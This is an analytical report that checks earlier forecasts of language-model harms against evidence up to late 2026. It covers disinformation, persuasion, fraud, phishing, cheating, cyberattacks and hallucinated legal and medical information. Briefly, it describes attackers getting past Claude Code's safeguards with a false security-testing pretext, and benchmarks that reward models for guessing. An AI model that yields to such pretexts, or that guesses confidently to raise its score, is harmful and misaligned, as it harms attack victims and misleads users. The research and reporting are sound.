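AI was expected to play a major role in the 2024 elections, as dozens of countries were voting and cheap image and voice generators were available to anyone. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, examined all 78 election deepfakes in a database kept by the magazine *Wired*. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (December 2024), they found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For example, some campaigns had used AI to translate speeches, and Venezuelan journalists had used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals.

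For each of the 39 deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the cost of making similar content without AI, by hiring an actor or a video editor. It was never more than a few hundred dollars. One video in the database turned out to feature a hired actor and no AI. They concluded that the demand for misinformation matters more than the supply, since people tend to accept false stories that fit what they already believe.

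Their sample contains only cases that journalists noticed, and AI reduces the effort of making a fake as well as the cost. A campaign that would never organise a shoot with an actor may well generate a video from a prompt. Atherton's 2026 entries in the AI Incident Database suggest that such fakes have become routine in at least one country. Before Kosovo's election of December 2025, reportedly AI-generated videos showed voters from abroad arriving at an airport in support of the party leader Albin Kurti. Similar videos of voters opposing him soon appeared. In May 2026, before another election, someone posted street interviews that also seem to have been AI-generated. These videos are a kind of false majority, made with invented people instead of invented comments. The database does not record whether they changed any votes.

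The US midterms of November 2026 are too recent for a study like Kapoor and Narayanan's. The foreign campaigns that OpenAI reported beforehand were minor. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two campaigns run by groups of accounts that probably originated in China. Nimmo said that one of them had joined a genuine American debate that was already under way. There was little evidence that either got much attention outside its own network. Both were about AI policy, so they are weak evidence about attempts to influence the vote itself.

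Most of the election evidence concerns video, images and audio, which were outside the scope of DeepMind's paper. A fake video can show a real politician saying something they never said, which is more convincing than a made-up quote in text. Because the forecast was about text, it should not be judged by the spread of election deepfakes in Kosovo or by their failure to cause the expected chaos in 2024.

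### Persuasion experiments

Experiments give more support to the second half of the forecast, that models would make disinformation more effective. In a survey experiment summarized by Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2024), Josh Goldstein and colleagues took six articles from real covert propaganda campaigns and had GPT-3 write articles on the same subjects. About 24% of people who had read no article agreed with the propaganda's claims, compared with 47% of those who read the real articles and 44% of those who read GPT-3's. The gap between the two sets of articles closed when people edited the prompts and discarded GPT-3's weaker attempts, which is the human selection that DeepMind's paper had described.

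Newer models can also respond to people's arguments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss politics with 19 language models across 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group.

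Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. Between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and telling it which strategy to use increased it by up to 27%. These are relative increases, so a 51% increase turns a shift of 10 points into one of about 15. The most persuasive setup moved people by an average of 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points if they had disagreed at the start.

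Personalisation, by contrast, added less than one point on average. The models persuaded mostly by filling their replies with factual claims, rather than by exploiting voters' personal details to manipulate them, as many people had feared. Many of these claims were wrong, and the methods that made a model more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. Weidinger and colleagues were therefore right to expect interactive propaganda to work well, but there is little evidence so far that tailoring it to the individual adds much.

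Experiments on real elections found smaller shifts. In a *Nature* paper published the same month, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the 2024 presidential candidates. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland produced shifts of around 10 points. Even the 3.9-point shift is several times the typical measured effect of American campaign advertisements.

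These participants had all agreed to take part in a study and paid attention to what they were given, but a covert campaign has to find an audience first. Suppose a chatbot could change the vote of one in every 50 opposing voters who talked to it. Changing 10,000 votes would then take 500,000 conversations. By comparison, the average Stop News video on YouTube got about 5,100 views.

### Whether supply was ever the bottleneck

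People who think the fear was overblown argue that the cost of writing never held propaganda back. There was already more of it than anyone could read, they say, and campaigns struggled mainly to get noticed and believed. The reports from 2026 fit this view well. Operators copied the scholarly articles they wanted and hired people to do credible research. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) found that AI-generated content did not seem to have been decisive for engagement, and that the popularity of the accounts posting it mattered more.

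The opposing case is that only failures are easy to count. A private conversation that changes someone's mind leaves no public record, unlike a fake account with four retweets, and the ratings omit operations that nobody has detected. The experiments also involve a kind of propaganda that known campaigns have hardly tried. If people come to rely on chatbots for political information, whoever controls or manipulates a popular one would already have an audience, so reaching people would no longer be the bottleneck. A shift of two or three points would be enough to decide a close election.

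The first argument explains the record up to 2026 better. Undetected operations may exist, but one that influenced many people would be hard to hide completely, and the most successful operation OpenAI found got most of its reach from older methods. The second argument is stronger as a warning about the future, but it doesn't support the original forecast, which was mostly about the cost of producing text.

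### Verdict

Campaigns run from several countries have used language models to produce disinformation. The harm has been small in scale, with few signs that the text reached large audiences or changed what they believed. DeepMind's forecast about cost was more accurate than that of Tamkin and colleagues, who had expected human writers to remain cheaper.

The forecasts got roughly half of the mechanism right. Models do draft propaganda cheaply for people to select from, but operators have also found them useful for editing and office paperwork. Flooding social media with generated text has had little visible effect. It may work better in public consultations, where officials have to read the submissions. A May 2026 entry in the AI Incident Database describes a tool, purportedly backed by the tobacco company Philip Morris, that reportedly generated responses opposing stricter EU rules.

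The 2021 label of "anticipated" was right about timing, since DCWeekly began using language models less than two years later. The change to "observed" in 2022 was premature because it wasn't based on an actual campaign.

The forecasts overestimated disinformation in text. It was one of 21 risks on DeepMind's list, but the 2022 paper gave it the fuller treatment reserved for observed risks, and OpenAI had built its early defences around it. There is little reason to think those defences prevented the predicted harm. OpenAI's bans come after an operation has started, Russian users get round its block on their country, and Stop News was still active ten months after OpenAI exposed it. The forecast about persuasion by conversation cannot be judged yet, because the evidence comes from experiments and none of the campaigns described here depended on such persuasion.

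## Fraud, exam cheating and cyberattacks

In their 2022 taxonomy, Weidinger and colleagues labelled fraud, exam cheating and cyberattacks "anticipated" and covered all three in a total of six sentences. They gave disinformation a full entry, with evidence and possible remedies.

Three of those sentences are about fraud. Criminals might train a model on a person's past speech to impersonate them. They might also use models to write personalised scam emails in bulk or to keep up a conversation with a victim. A single sentence covers cheating, in which people may pass off a model's text as their own, for instance in an exam.

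On cyberattacks, the paper repeats a suggestion by the developers of a coding assistant that such tools might make polymorphic malware cheaper to develop. Such malware keeps changing its code so that antivirus programs don't recognise it. The paper adds that disinformation about computer security could distract specialists from real weaknesses. It also predicts that malicious uses in general will spread as more people get access to language models.

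### Losses from fraud

Fraud later made up most of the recorded malicious use. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's incident tracker, 329 of the 426 incidents listed under malicious actors (77%) involve fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. Because incident databases are biased, losses are a better guide to the scale of fraud.

The best official figures come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). IC3, the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, collects reports from victims of online crime, mostly in the United States. In 2025 it counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time, recording 22,364 with losses of $893 million. These complaints made up 2% of all complaints and accounted for 4% of the $20.9 billion in total losses. The average loss per AI-related complaint was about $40,000, almost twice the overall average.

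| Type of crime | AI-related losses | All losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632 million | $8,649 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise (posing as a boss or supplier to redirect payments) | $30 million | $3,047 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $19 million | $2,135 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and other confidence scams | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
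| Employment fraud | $13 million | $363 million | 3.5% |
| Phishing and spoofing | $10 million | $216 million | 4.8% |

These figures probably miss a lot of AI use. According to PPC Land's *AI linked fraud costs Americans 893 million FBI reports for 2025*, IC3 counts a complaint as AI-related only if the person filing it mentioned AI. Many victims have no way of knowing whether the scammer used AI. When an FBI operation contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, 78% had not realised that they were being scammed.

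The count could also be too high in places. Someone who loses money to a fake "AI trading" scheme may well mention AI in the complaint, even if the criminals never used a model. And when criminals did use a model, the scam might have worked without it.

The overall trend doesn't show how much AI contributed, because online fraud losses were growing even faster before criminals had good language models. Losses reported to IC3 grew by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, and ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that period. Since then they have grown by between 21% and 33% a year. AI also doesn't seem to have changed who loses the most. People aged 60 and over account for 39% of AI-related losses and 37% of all losses.

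### Text, cloned voices and video

DeepMind's forecast covered only text, but much of the publicity about AI fraud concerns cloned voices and faces. The $893 million therefore supports the forecast only to the extent that the criminals used AI-generated text.

The FBI does not divide the losses that way. In investment fraud, the largest category, scammers use chatbots to generate thousands of conversations that look different to each victim, and they also advertise fake schemes with AI-generated videos of celebrities and executives. Victims reported losing just over $5 million in 2025 to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble. This is the clearest figure for voice cloning, and it is less than 1% of AI-related losses. A single deepfake video call led to a much larger loss in early 2024, when an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent fraudsters about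 $25 million after speaking with what appeared to be senior colleagues.

The most common purpose of the AI systems in the MIT incident tracker is generating deepfake videos. But the tracker probably overstates the role of video, because deepfakes are more newsworthy than machine-written messages.

Better evidence about text comes from inside the scam industry. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied romance-baiting, in which scammers befriend or court someone for weeks before steering them towards a fake cryptocurrency platform. Between 2022 and 2025, the team interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Most were low-level workers, mainly survivors of human trafficking.

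Insiders helped Gressel and colleagues map one operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff. About 87% of the staff found victims and built trust, mostly by text and using scripts. One worker recalled copying and pasting ready-made dialogue. Managers took over to extract the money. The researchers found that scam organisations already used language models widely, including for translation. They didn't find that models had replaced the workforce, but most of the workforce's job is the kind of conversation that DeepMind's paper described.

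### Tests of scam messages

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a model could do this work alone. For a week, 22 people exchanged messages with two partners they believed were human, though one was a language model set up to text like a person. Participants reported more trust in the model, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the human operators. The sample is small, and agreeing to a request in a study is very different from handing over one's savings. Still, the result suggests that criminals could automate the slowest part of the scam without making it less convincing.

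Monitoring, one of the main remedies for malicious use in the 2022 paper, may not help much against romance-baiting scams. Three popular safety filters flagged none of the romance-baiting conversations. The messages are friendly and supportive, and they don't look criminal until someone brings up an investment.

Phishing is a shorter form of deception, usually an email that tries to get the recipient to click on a link or reveal a password. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people, mainly through universities, who expected to receive targeted marketing emails. The researchers randomly divided them into four groups and recorded who clicked on a link:

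| Type of email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic phishing | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI, with human help | 56% |

The AI tool searched for each person online, compiled a profile and wrote an email based on it. The profiles were accurate and useful for 88% of participants and wrong for 4%. A year earlier, models had needed human help to do as well as experts.

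With about 25 people in each group, one extra click moves a result by four percentage points. The human experts also wrote one email for their whole group, offering a research collaboration, while the AI tailored each message to the recipient. The experiment shows a model can match a competent human phisher without supervision, but not that it writes better emails. The model's main advantage is its lower cost. Heiding and colleagues estimated that automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when the audience is large.

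Personalisation did little to make chatbots more persuasive about politics, but it seems to matter more in fraud, where a few correct details can make a stranger pass for a colleague. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated emails that a model had written from people's social media posts as less suspicious than real phishing emails. The more personalised they rated one of the model's emails, the less suspicious they tended to find it. These were ratings rather than clicks, so they are weaker evidence of how many people would fall for the emails.

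Defenders can also use language models to detect phishing. Heiding and colleagues had Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet sort 381 emails. It caught 97% of the phishing emails and flagged none of the 18 legitimate ones. Click rates from experiments may therefore overstate how often criminals get clicks when inboxes are well defended.

### Cheating

Passing off machine-written text as one's own requires no victim or technical skill, and it increased sharply soon after ChatGPT came out. The *Student Generative AI Survey 2025*, by Josh Freeman of the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, found that 88% of about 1,000 UK undergraduates had used generative AI for assessed work, up from 53% a year earlier. Most of this use was not obviously cheating, as students commonly asked for explanations of concepts or summaries of articles. But 18% had included AI-generated text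 directly in their work, which is much closer to what the 2022 paper described.

Universities catch only a small fraction of that number. In June 2025 *The Guardian* reported almost 7,000 proven cases of cheating with AI at British universities in the academic year 2023–24, or 5.1 per 1,000 students, up from 1.6 the year before. Some of the students in Freeman's 18% may have had permission to use AI, but poor detection probably explains much of the gap. In an experiment at the University of Reading, Peter Scarfe and colleagues submitted answers written by GPT-4 to unsupervised online psychology exams under the names of invented students. Markers failed to flag 94% of the submissions, which on average scored higher than those of real students.

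It is less clear whether more students now cheat. *The Guardian* found that proven cases of ordinary plagiarism fell from 19 per 1,000 students in 2019–20 to 15.2 in 2023–24, so some students may have switched methods. Victor Lee, Denise Pope and colleagues at Stanford had been surveying American high school students about cheating since before ChatGPT was released. Between 60% and 70% admitted to some form of cheating in the previous month, and that share did not rise in 2023.

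Those surveys cover only the first months of ChatGPT, and the number of students who cheat doesn't measure all of the harm. A chatbot can write a complete essay that matches nothing online, whereas a student who copies a paragraph from a website still has to write the rest, and software can find the source. Even if the number of students who cheat stayed the same, teachers would now learn much less from an unsupervised essay about what a student can do.

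### Cyberattacks before 2026

The malware forecast came from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI published in July 2021. The paper introduced Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained further on computer code, which powered the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Chen and colleagues judged that Codex did not yet make malware materially easier to develop, but they were more worried about its successors. A model can write the same program differently each time, which could help criminals evade antivirus software that checks for known malicious code. The paper suggested that limiting and monitoring access could contain the threat in the near term.

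For several years there was little sign that language models had brought a major change in cyberattacks. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had shut down accounts belonging to five hacking groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had used OpenAI's models for tasks such as translation, research and fixing code. OpenAI concluded that its models gave them only limited, incremental help.

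Incident records suggest much the same. The MIT AI Risk Repository found very few cyberattacks among recent malicious incidents. In 2025 the FBI received 893 complaints about malware and 3,611 about ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. AI came up in 42 of the malware complaints and 16 of the ransomware complaints. These counts are weak evidence of how criminals wrote the software, because a company locked out of its files has no particular reason to know.

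In November 2025, Google's security researchers reported malware of the kind Chen and colleagues had described. The experimental program, called PROMPTFLUX, was designed to use Google's Gemini model to rewrite its own code so that it would be harder to detect. PROMPTFLUX was still in development and could not yet break into a victim's network.

The same month, Anthropic reported a more serious case. A group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. The attackers got round the model's safeguards partly by pretending to work for a security firm that was testing its clients' defences. By Anthropic's estimate, the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at only a few decisions. Some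 of the passwords that Claude listed as found did not work, which slowed the attackers down.

The attackers in this campaign relied mostly on ordinary, freely available security tools, and polymorphic malware played no important part. The model operated these tools, a use that neither Chen and colleagues nor DeepMind's 2022 paper had described in their forecasts about malware.

### The rise in autumn 2026

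By late 2026, attacks of this kind no longer required a state's resources. *FBI warning* (2026), a November alert reprinted in the Salina Post, describes the misuse of Artex, a free tool that uses a language model to automate security testing. The alert warns that Artex lets people with little technical expertise carry out complex attacks. Various attackers had used it since at least August against organisations in finance, health care, energy and other sectors. Some went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours. In South Korea, attackers took the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions. Artex's developer took the original offline in October, but copies were still spreading.

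The timing is fairly well documented, although the evidence came late. In early November the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of an unprecedented rise in attacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that AI was already finding many more software flaws, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited them. Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

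On 5 December the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) described a broader shift towards largely automated attacks. (A presidential order requires American agencies to call AI "super intelligence".) The US cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) noted that the FBI did not name the government bodies affected or announce any arrests. Neither agency has published totals for attacks or losses, so it is hard to say how large the rise was.

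The NCSC did not consider the attacks novel, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses with tools that offered only what a typical attacker could already get. However, the attacks were faster, cheaper, more thorough and more persistent than before. They were easy to detect, at least for now, and ordinary good security would have prevented nearly all of them.

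This can be true even though the FBI has said that Artex lets people with minimal expertise carry out complex attacks, because a tool that offers little to a professional can still be new to an amateur. Old weaknesses also become more dangerous when attackers can find them with almost no effort. The NCSC gave the example of a forgotten digital key, which might once have gone unnoticed for years but which an attacker can now find in minutes.

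Attackers may soon be able to go beyond familiar methods. On 1 December the NCSC published a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. The post warned about what the newest models can do, whereas the NCSC's November findings described attacks that had already happened.

### Why fraud came first

Fraud needs little more than fluent text, which models could already produce in 2022. A person can check each message before sending it, and most messages can fail without ruining the scam. If a scammer writes to 10,000 people and 9,990 ignore the message, the other ten may still make the effort worthwhile. Scam compounds already had scripts, staff and ways of moving money, so they could add a model to one part of the business without changing the rest. Cheating is even easier because the student needs only one good answer and can read it before handing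 it in.

A cyberattack usually requires a series of steps that all have to work. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time and can't correct its mistakes will complete a 20-step attack about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). At 99% per step, it will succeed 82% of the time. A modest gain in reliability can therefore turn a model that rarely succeeds into one that usually does. Real attacks are less rigid, since an agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools) can try again after a failure, but early models were bad at recovering from errors.

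DeepMind's expectation that misuse would spread with access fits the evidence on cyberattacks well. The NCSC attributed the low cost of the new attacks largely to free hacking tools combined with either cheap, capable open models or access to commercial models through illicit resellers. Developers also cannot monitor the use of downloaded models.

Some of the apparent delay may be due to undetected use. Attackers could have used models for years to write code or look for weaknesses without leaving a trace, so AI-assisted hacking may have begun earlier than the reports suggest. The autumn attacks were unusually visible because the tools sent bursts of traffic and sometimes left their names in the records. But undetected use would not easily explain why two national agencies noticed a sharp change within a few weeks of each other.

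### Verdicts

**The forecasts underestimated fraud.** The 2022 paper gave it three sentences, but it became the most common kind of malicious incident, with hundreds of millions of dollars in reported losses in one country in one year. The forecasts were right about long conversations with victims, and experiments support their claims about personalised emails. Impersonation also happened, but the best-known cases used cloned voices and faces rather than a model trained to imitate someone's way of speaking. The "anticipated" label was right about timing, since criminals adopted the technology within about three years. The case that fraud was underestimated would be weaker if most of the losses came from video, or from scams that would have succeeded without the technology.

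**Cheating was also under-predicted**, and by a wider margin relative to the attention it received. The forecast was one sentence long, and within three years almost one in five British undergraduates surveyed had put machine-written text into assessed work. Students cheated in the way the forecast described, and the practice spread quickly once chatbots were free to use. The harm to any one person is usually small, and some of the cheating replaces older kinds, but it has undermined a form of assessment that schools and universities everywhere rely on.

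**Cyberattacks were also under-predicted, though this became apparent only in autumn 2026.** A year earlier, the forecast's two sentences on them would have seemed about right, since there had been one major public case and few recorded incidents. The forecast also got the main mechanism wrong. Self-rewriting malware has remained marginal, while the attacks that alarmed governments came from models operating existing tools. The omission is understandable because Weidinger and colleagues considered only the language models of their time, which could not operate such tools. But anyone who prepared only for the threat they described would have improved their antivirus software without removing forgotten access keys.

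## False information, above all in law and medicine

Chatbots can also mislead people unintentionally. Weidinger and colleagues expected these errors to do the worst harm in fields such as medicine and law. Users might injure themselves by following a wrong dosage, or unknowingly commit a crime after getting bad advice about which drugs or weapons are legal.

### Why a likely sentence can be false

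The forecast rests on the fact that language models learn to predict likely text, which may not be true. People write fiction, tell lies and leave outdated pages online, and a model learns from all of it. Weidinger and colleagues argued that even a training set of only true sentences would not solve the problem, because word patterns are a poor guide to truth. For example, "birds can fly" and "birds cannot fly" have almost the same wording but opposite meanings. They noted that larger models answered factual questions better, but thought that size alone would probably not be enough and that developers might also need to connect models to a search engine or a separate store of documents.

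They also suggested that there may be a theoretical limit on how well a language model can tell whether a statement is true. For example, the truth of "Obama is US president" depends on when someone says it. A model that has only processed text, with nothing to connect the words to the world, may be unable to judge whether it is true.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, made the first argument more precise. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model trained only to predict text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

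Kalai and colleagues also described a cause missing from the 2022 paper. Most tests of AI models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and 0 by declining to answer, so developers who aim for high scores end up rewarding guesses. If tests deducted a point for each wrong answer, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above 50%.

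Models can make far fewer errors by declining to answer more questions. On a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The later GPT-5-thinking-mini got only 26% wrong because it declined to answer about half of the questions. It got slightly fewer right, at 22%.

The theoretical limit has become hard to test because the main commercial chatbots no longer rely on their training text alone. For example, a chatbot with web search can look up who is president today.

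### Invented citations in court

In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief in *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline, that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real and got the reply that it was. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, began collecting similar cases in April 2025. His database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on false AI-generated material, usually fake citations, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It had about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By late November 2026 the total had reached 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet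 the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, often because they can't get a lawyer, as Hicks (2026) noted in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Of the 50 cases in Charlotin's list for two weeks in January 2026, 28 involved people without a lawyer, and 21 ended in a warning. A few people faced much worse consequences. A court in Tel Aviv dismissed a claim, and a federal court in Texas recommended permanently dismissing a case.

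Lawyers can face heavier penalties. A federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California attorney from a case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a case in which the court imposed $15,000 in punitive sanctions on each attorney.

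In 2026 the problem affected some of the best-known American law firms. In April, Sullivan & Cromwell apologized to a New York bankruptcy judge for an emergency motion that contained invented material, according to Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026). The firm's policy required lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything", as Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* reported. The errors also got through a second review, according to Mukunda's *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype* (2026). Earlier in the year, lawyers at Boies Schiller had apologized for failing to catch false material that a lawyer at another firm had produced with AI.

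An invented case does the most damage if a judge believes it. Atherton's 2026 batch of incidents includes a ruling by an Indian company tribunal that reportedly relied on precedents an AI system had made up. More often, the other side or the judge notices, and the result is wasted time and money. Charlotin doesn't consider fake citations a major problem. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," he told Robert. American courts alone receive tens of millions of new cases a year, though nobody knows how many fake citations go unnoticed.

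The number of cases per quarter has also started to fall. Charlotin counted 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and he attributes most of the decline to better models. Late additions will shrink the decline a little. The database held 2,184 cases on 10 October, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal software company, and gained 150 in the next six weeks. Only 117 of the cases it then held dated from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were older. Many more late additions would be needed to cancel the drop of 86 between the first and third quarters.

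However, less obvious errors may be replacing the invented cases. A false description of a real case is harder to catch than an invented case, because someone has to read the decision instead of just looking up the citation. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute in which a lawyer admitted using AI without checking the citations and filed a corrected brief. The correction removed the quotation marks from the fabricated quotations but left the inaccurate descriptions in place.

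### Medical advice

Weidinger and colleagues' evidence on medical advice came from a test with a fictitious patient, and most of the good evidence still comes from experiments. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford ran one of the most informative, a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. They gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, from treating it at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants consulted one of three language models, while a control group used whatever source they liked.

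| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models working alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people with chatbots did no better than the control group. They often left out important details, and the models mixed good suggestions with bad ones. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in similar words. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. The models in the trial, which included GPT-4o, are now old, and newer ones may respond with better questions. But because the models had ample medical knowledge, a test of that knowledge would not have revealed this problem.

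Professionals can benefit more from a model. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI on a tool that reviews clinicians' decisions during a visit and warns them of possible mistakes. In a 2025 study of 39,849 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patients' reports of how they felt afterwards did not differ significantly between the two groups.

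Documented injuries are rare. In 2025, doctors in Seattle described a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride from his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He developed bromide poisoning, with paranoia and hallucinations, and spent three weeks in hospital. The doctors never saw his conversation. When they asked ChatGPT themselves what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and gave no specific health warning. This is close to the harm that the 2022 paper predicted from wrong dosages. (Harm to people who confide in chatbots while in distress involves more than false information, and the next section covers it.)

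A few case reports are weak evidence of how many people have been harmed. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. If one in 1,000 of them were harmed, that would be more than 230,000 people a week. Someone would probably have noticed harm on that scale by now, but a rate a hundred times lower could easily go unnoticed, because a doctor treating a strange illness may never ask about chatbots.

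### Voting and news

Voting rules are hard to get right because they vary between states and counties and change from one election to the next. Before the US midterms of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots and AI search tools common voter questions. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in an October sample were wrong or outdated. Errors in 5.9% of answers could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline.

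Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated voting information in one answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit got comparable results on the web version, as McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*.

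Other tests that year had similar or worse results. ISD judged in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) that 12% of English answers could meaningfully mislead voters and that another 16% were incomplete or unclear. Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). For *The Washington Post*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) had six chatbots write more than 3,000 guides using addresses in every American county, as described in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*. ChatGPT included a nonexistent Missouri Senate race.

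These results are probably better than those from 2024, when testers for Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* rated about half of the answers inaccurate. The tests used different questions and standards, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. CyberScoop also found that newer chatbots avoided some of the obvious errors that earlier ones made.

Chatbots can also pick up errors when they search the web. Many of the mistakes in the *Post*'s voter guides came from websites that had wrong information and seemed to have been written with AI. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found in August 2025 that leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of answers to prompts about the news, up from 18% a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). The chatbots declined to answer 31% of the prompts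 in 2024 but none in 2025, after gaining access to the web.

Weidinger and colleagues also feared that misinformed users would become more confident in unfounded opinions and that trust in shared information would erode. There is some evidence against the first of these fears. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots asked about false narratives debunked them about three-quarters of the time. In a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello and colleagues, people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held fell by about 20% on average after they talked to GPT-4, and the effect lasted at least two months.

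### Fewer errors per answer, more answers

Error rates have fallen as developers added search and trained models further. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that, with web search, GPT-5's answers were about 45% less likely to contain a factual error than GPT-4o's. But the total number of errors also depends on how many questions people ask:

wrong answers = questions × error rate

A chatbot can become more accurate and still give more wrong answers in total, if its use grows faster than its error rate falls. If people ask 100 million factual questions a day and 20% of the answers are wrong, the chatbot gives 20 million wrong answers a day. If the error rate later falls to 5% while the number of questions grows to 800 million, it gives 40 million. Eightfold growth is realistic, since ChatGPT went from 100 million weekly users in November 2023 to 800 million in October 2025.

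The court cases show that the total can also fall while use grows. In one survey cited by Hicks, 96% of summer associates at law firms used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. Yet fewer cases reached Charlotin's database each quarter. Better models are one reason, and another may be that judges' sanctions gave lawyers a strong incentive to check.

### People who did not check

A false answer usually does harm only if somebody acts on it. When false AI-generated material ended up in court, Li and colleagues therefore recorded both hallucination by the system and improper use by a person who had failed to review its output, and they considered both failures necessary for the harm. Improper use contributed to 23 of their 499 incidents.

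Carelessness doesn't fully explain why users rely on false information. People turn to a chatbot because they lack the time or knowledge to find the answer themselves, and someone who could reliably spot a false legal citation might not have needed the chatbot. Specialist tools don't fully solve the problem either. Varun Magesh and colleagues found that legal research products that look up real documents still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes.

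Errors from language models can mislead experts too. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors, all trained in using AI, six written cases to diagnose with ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the recommendations. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others.

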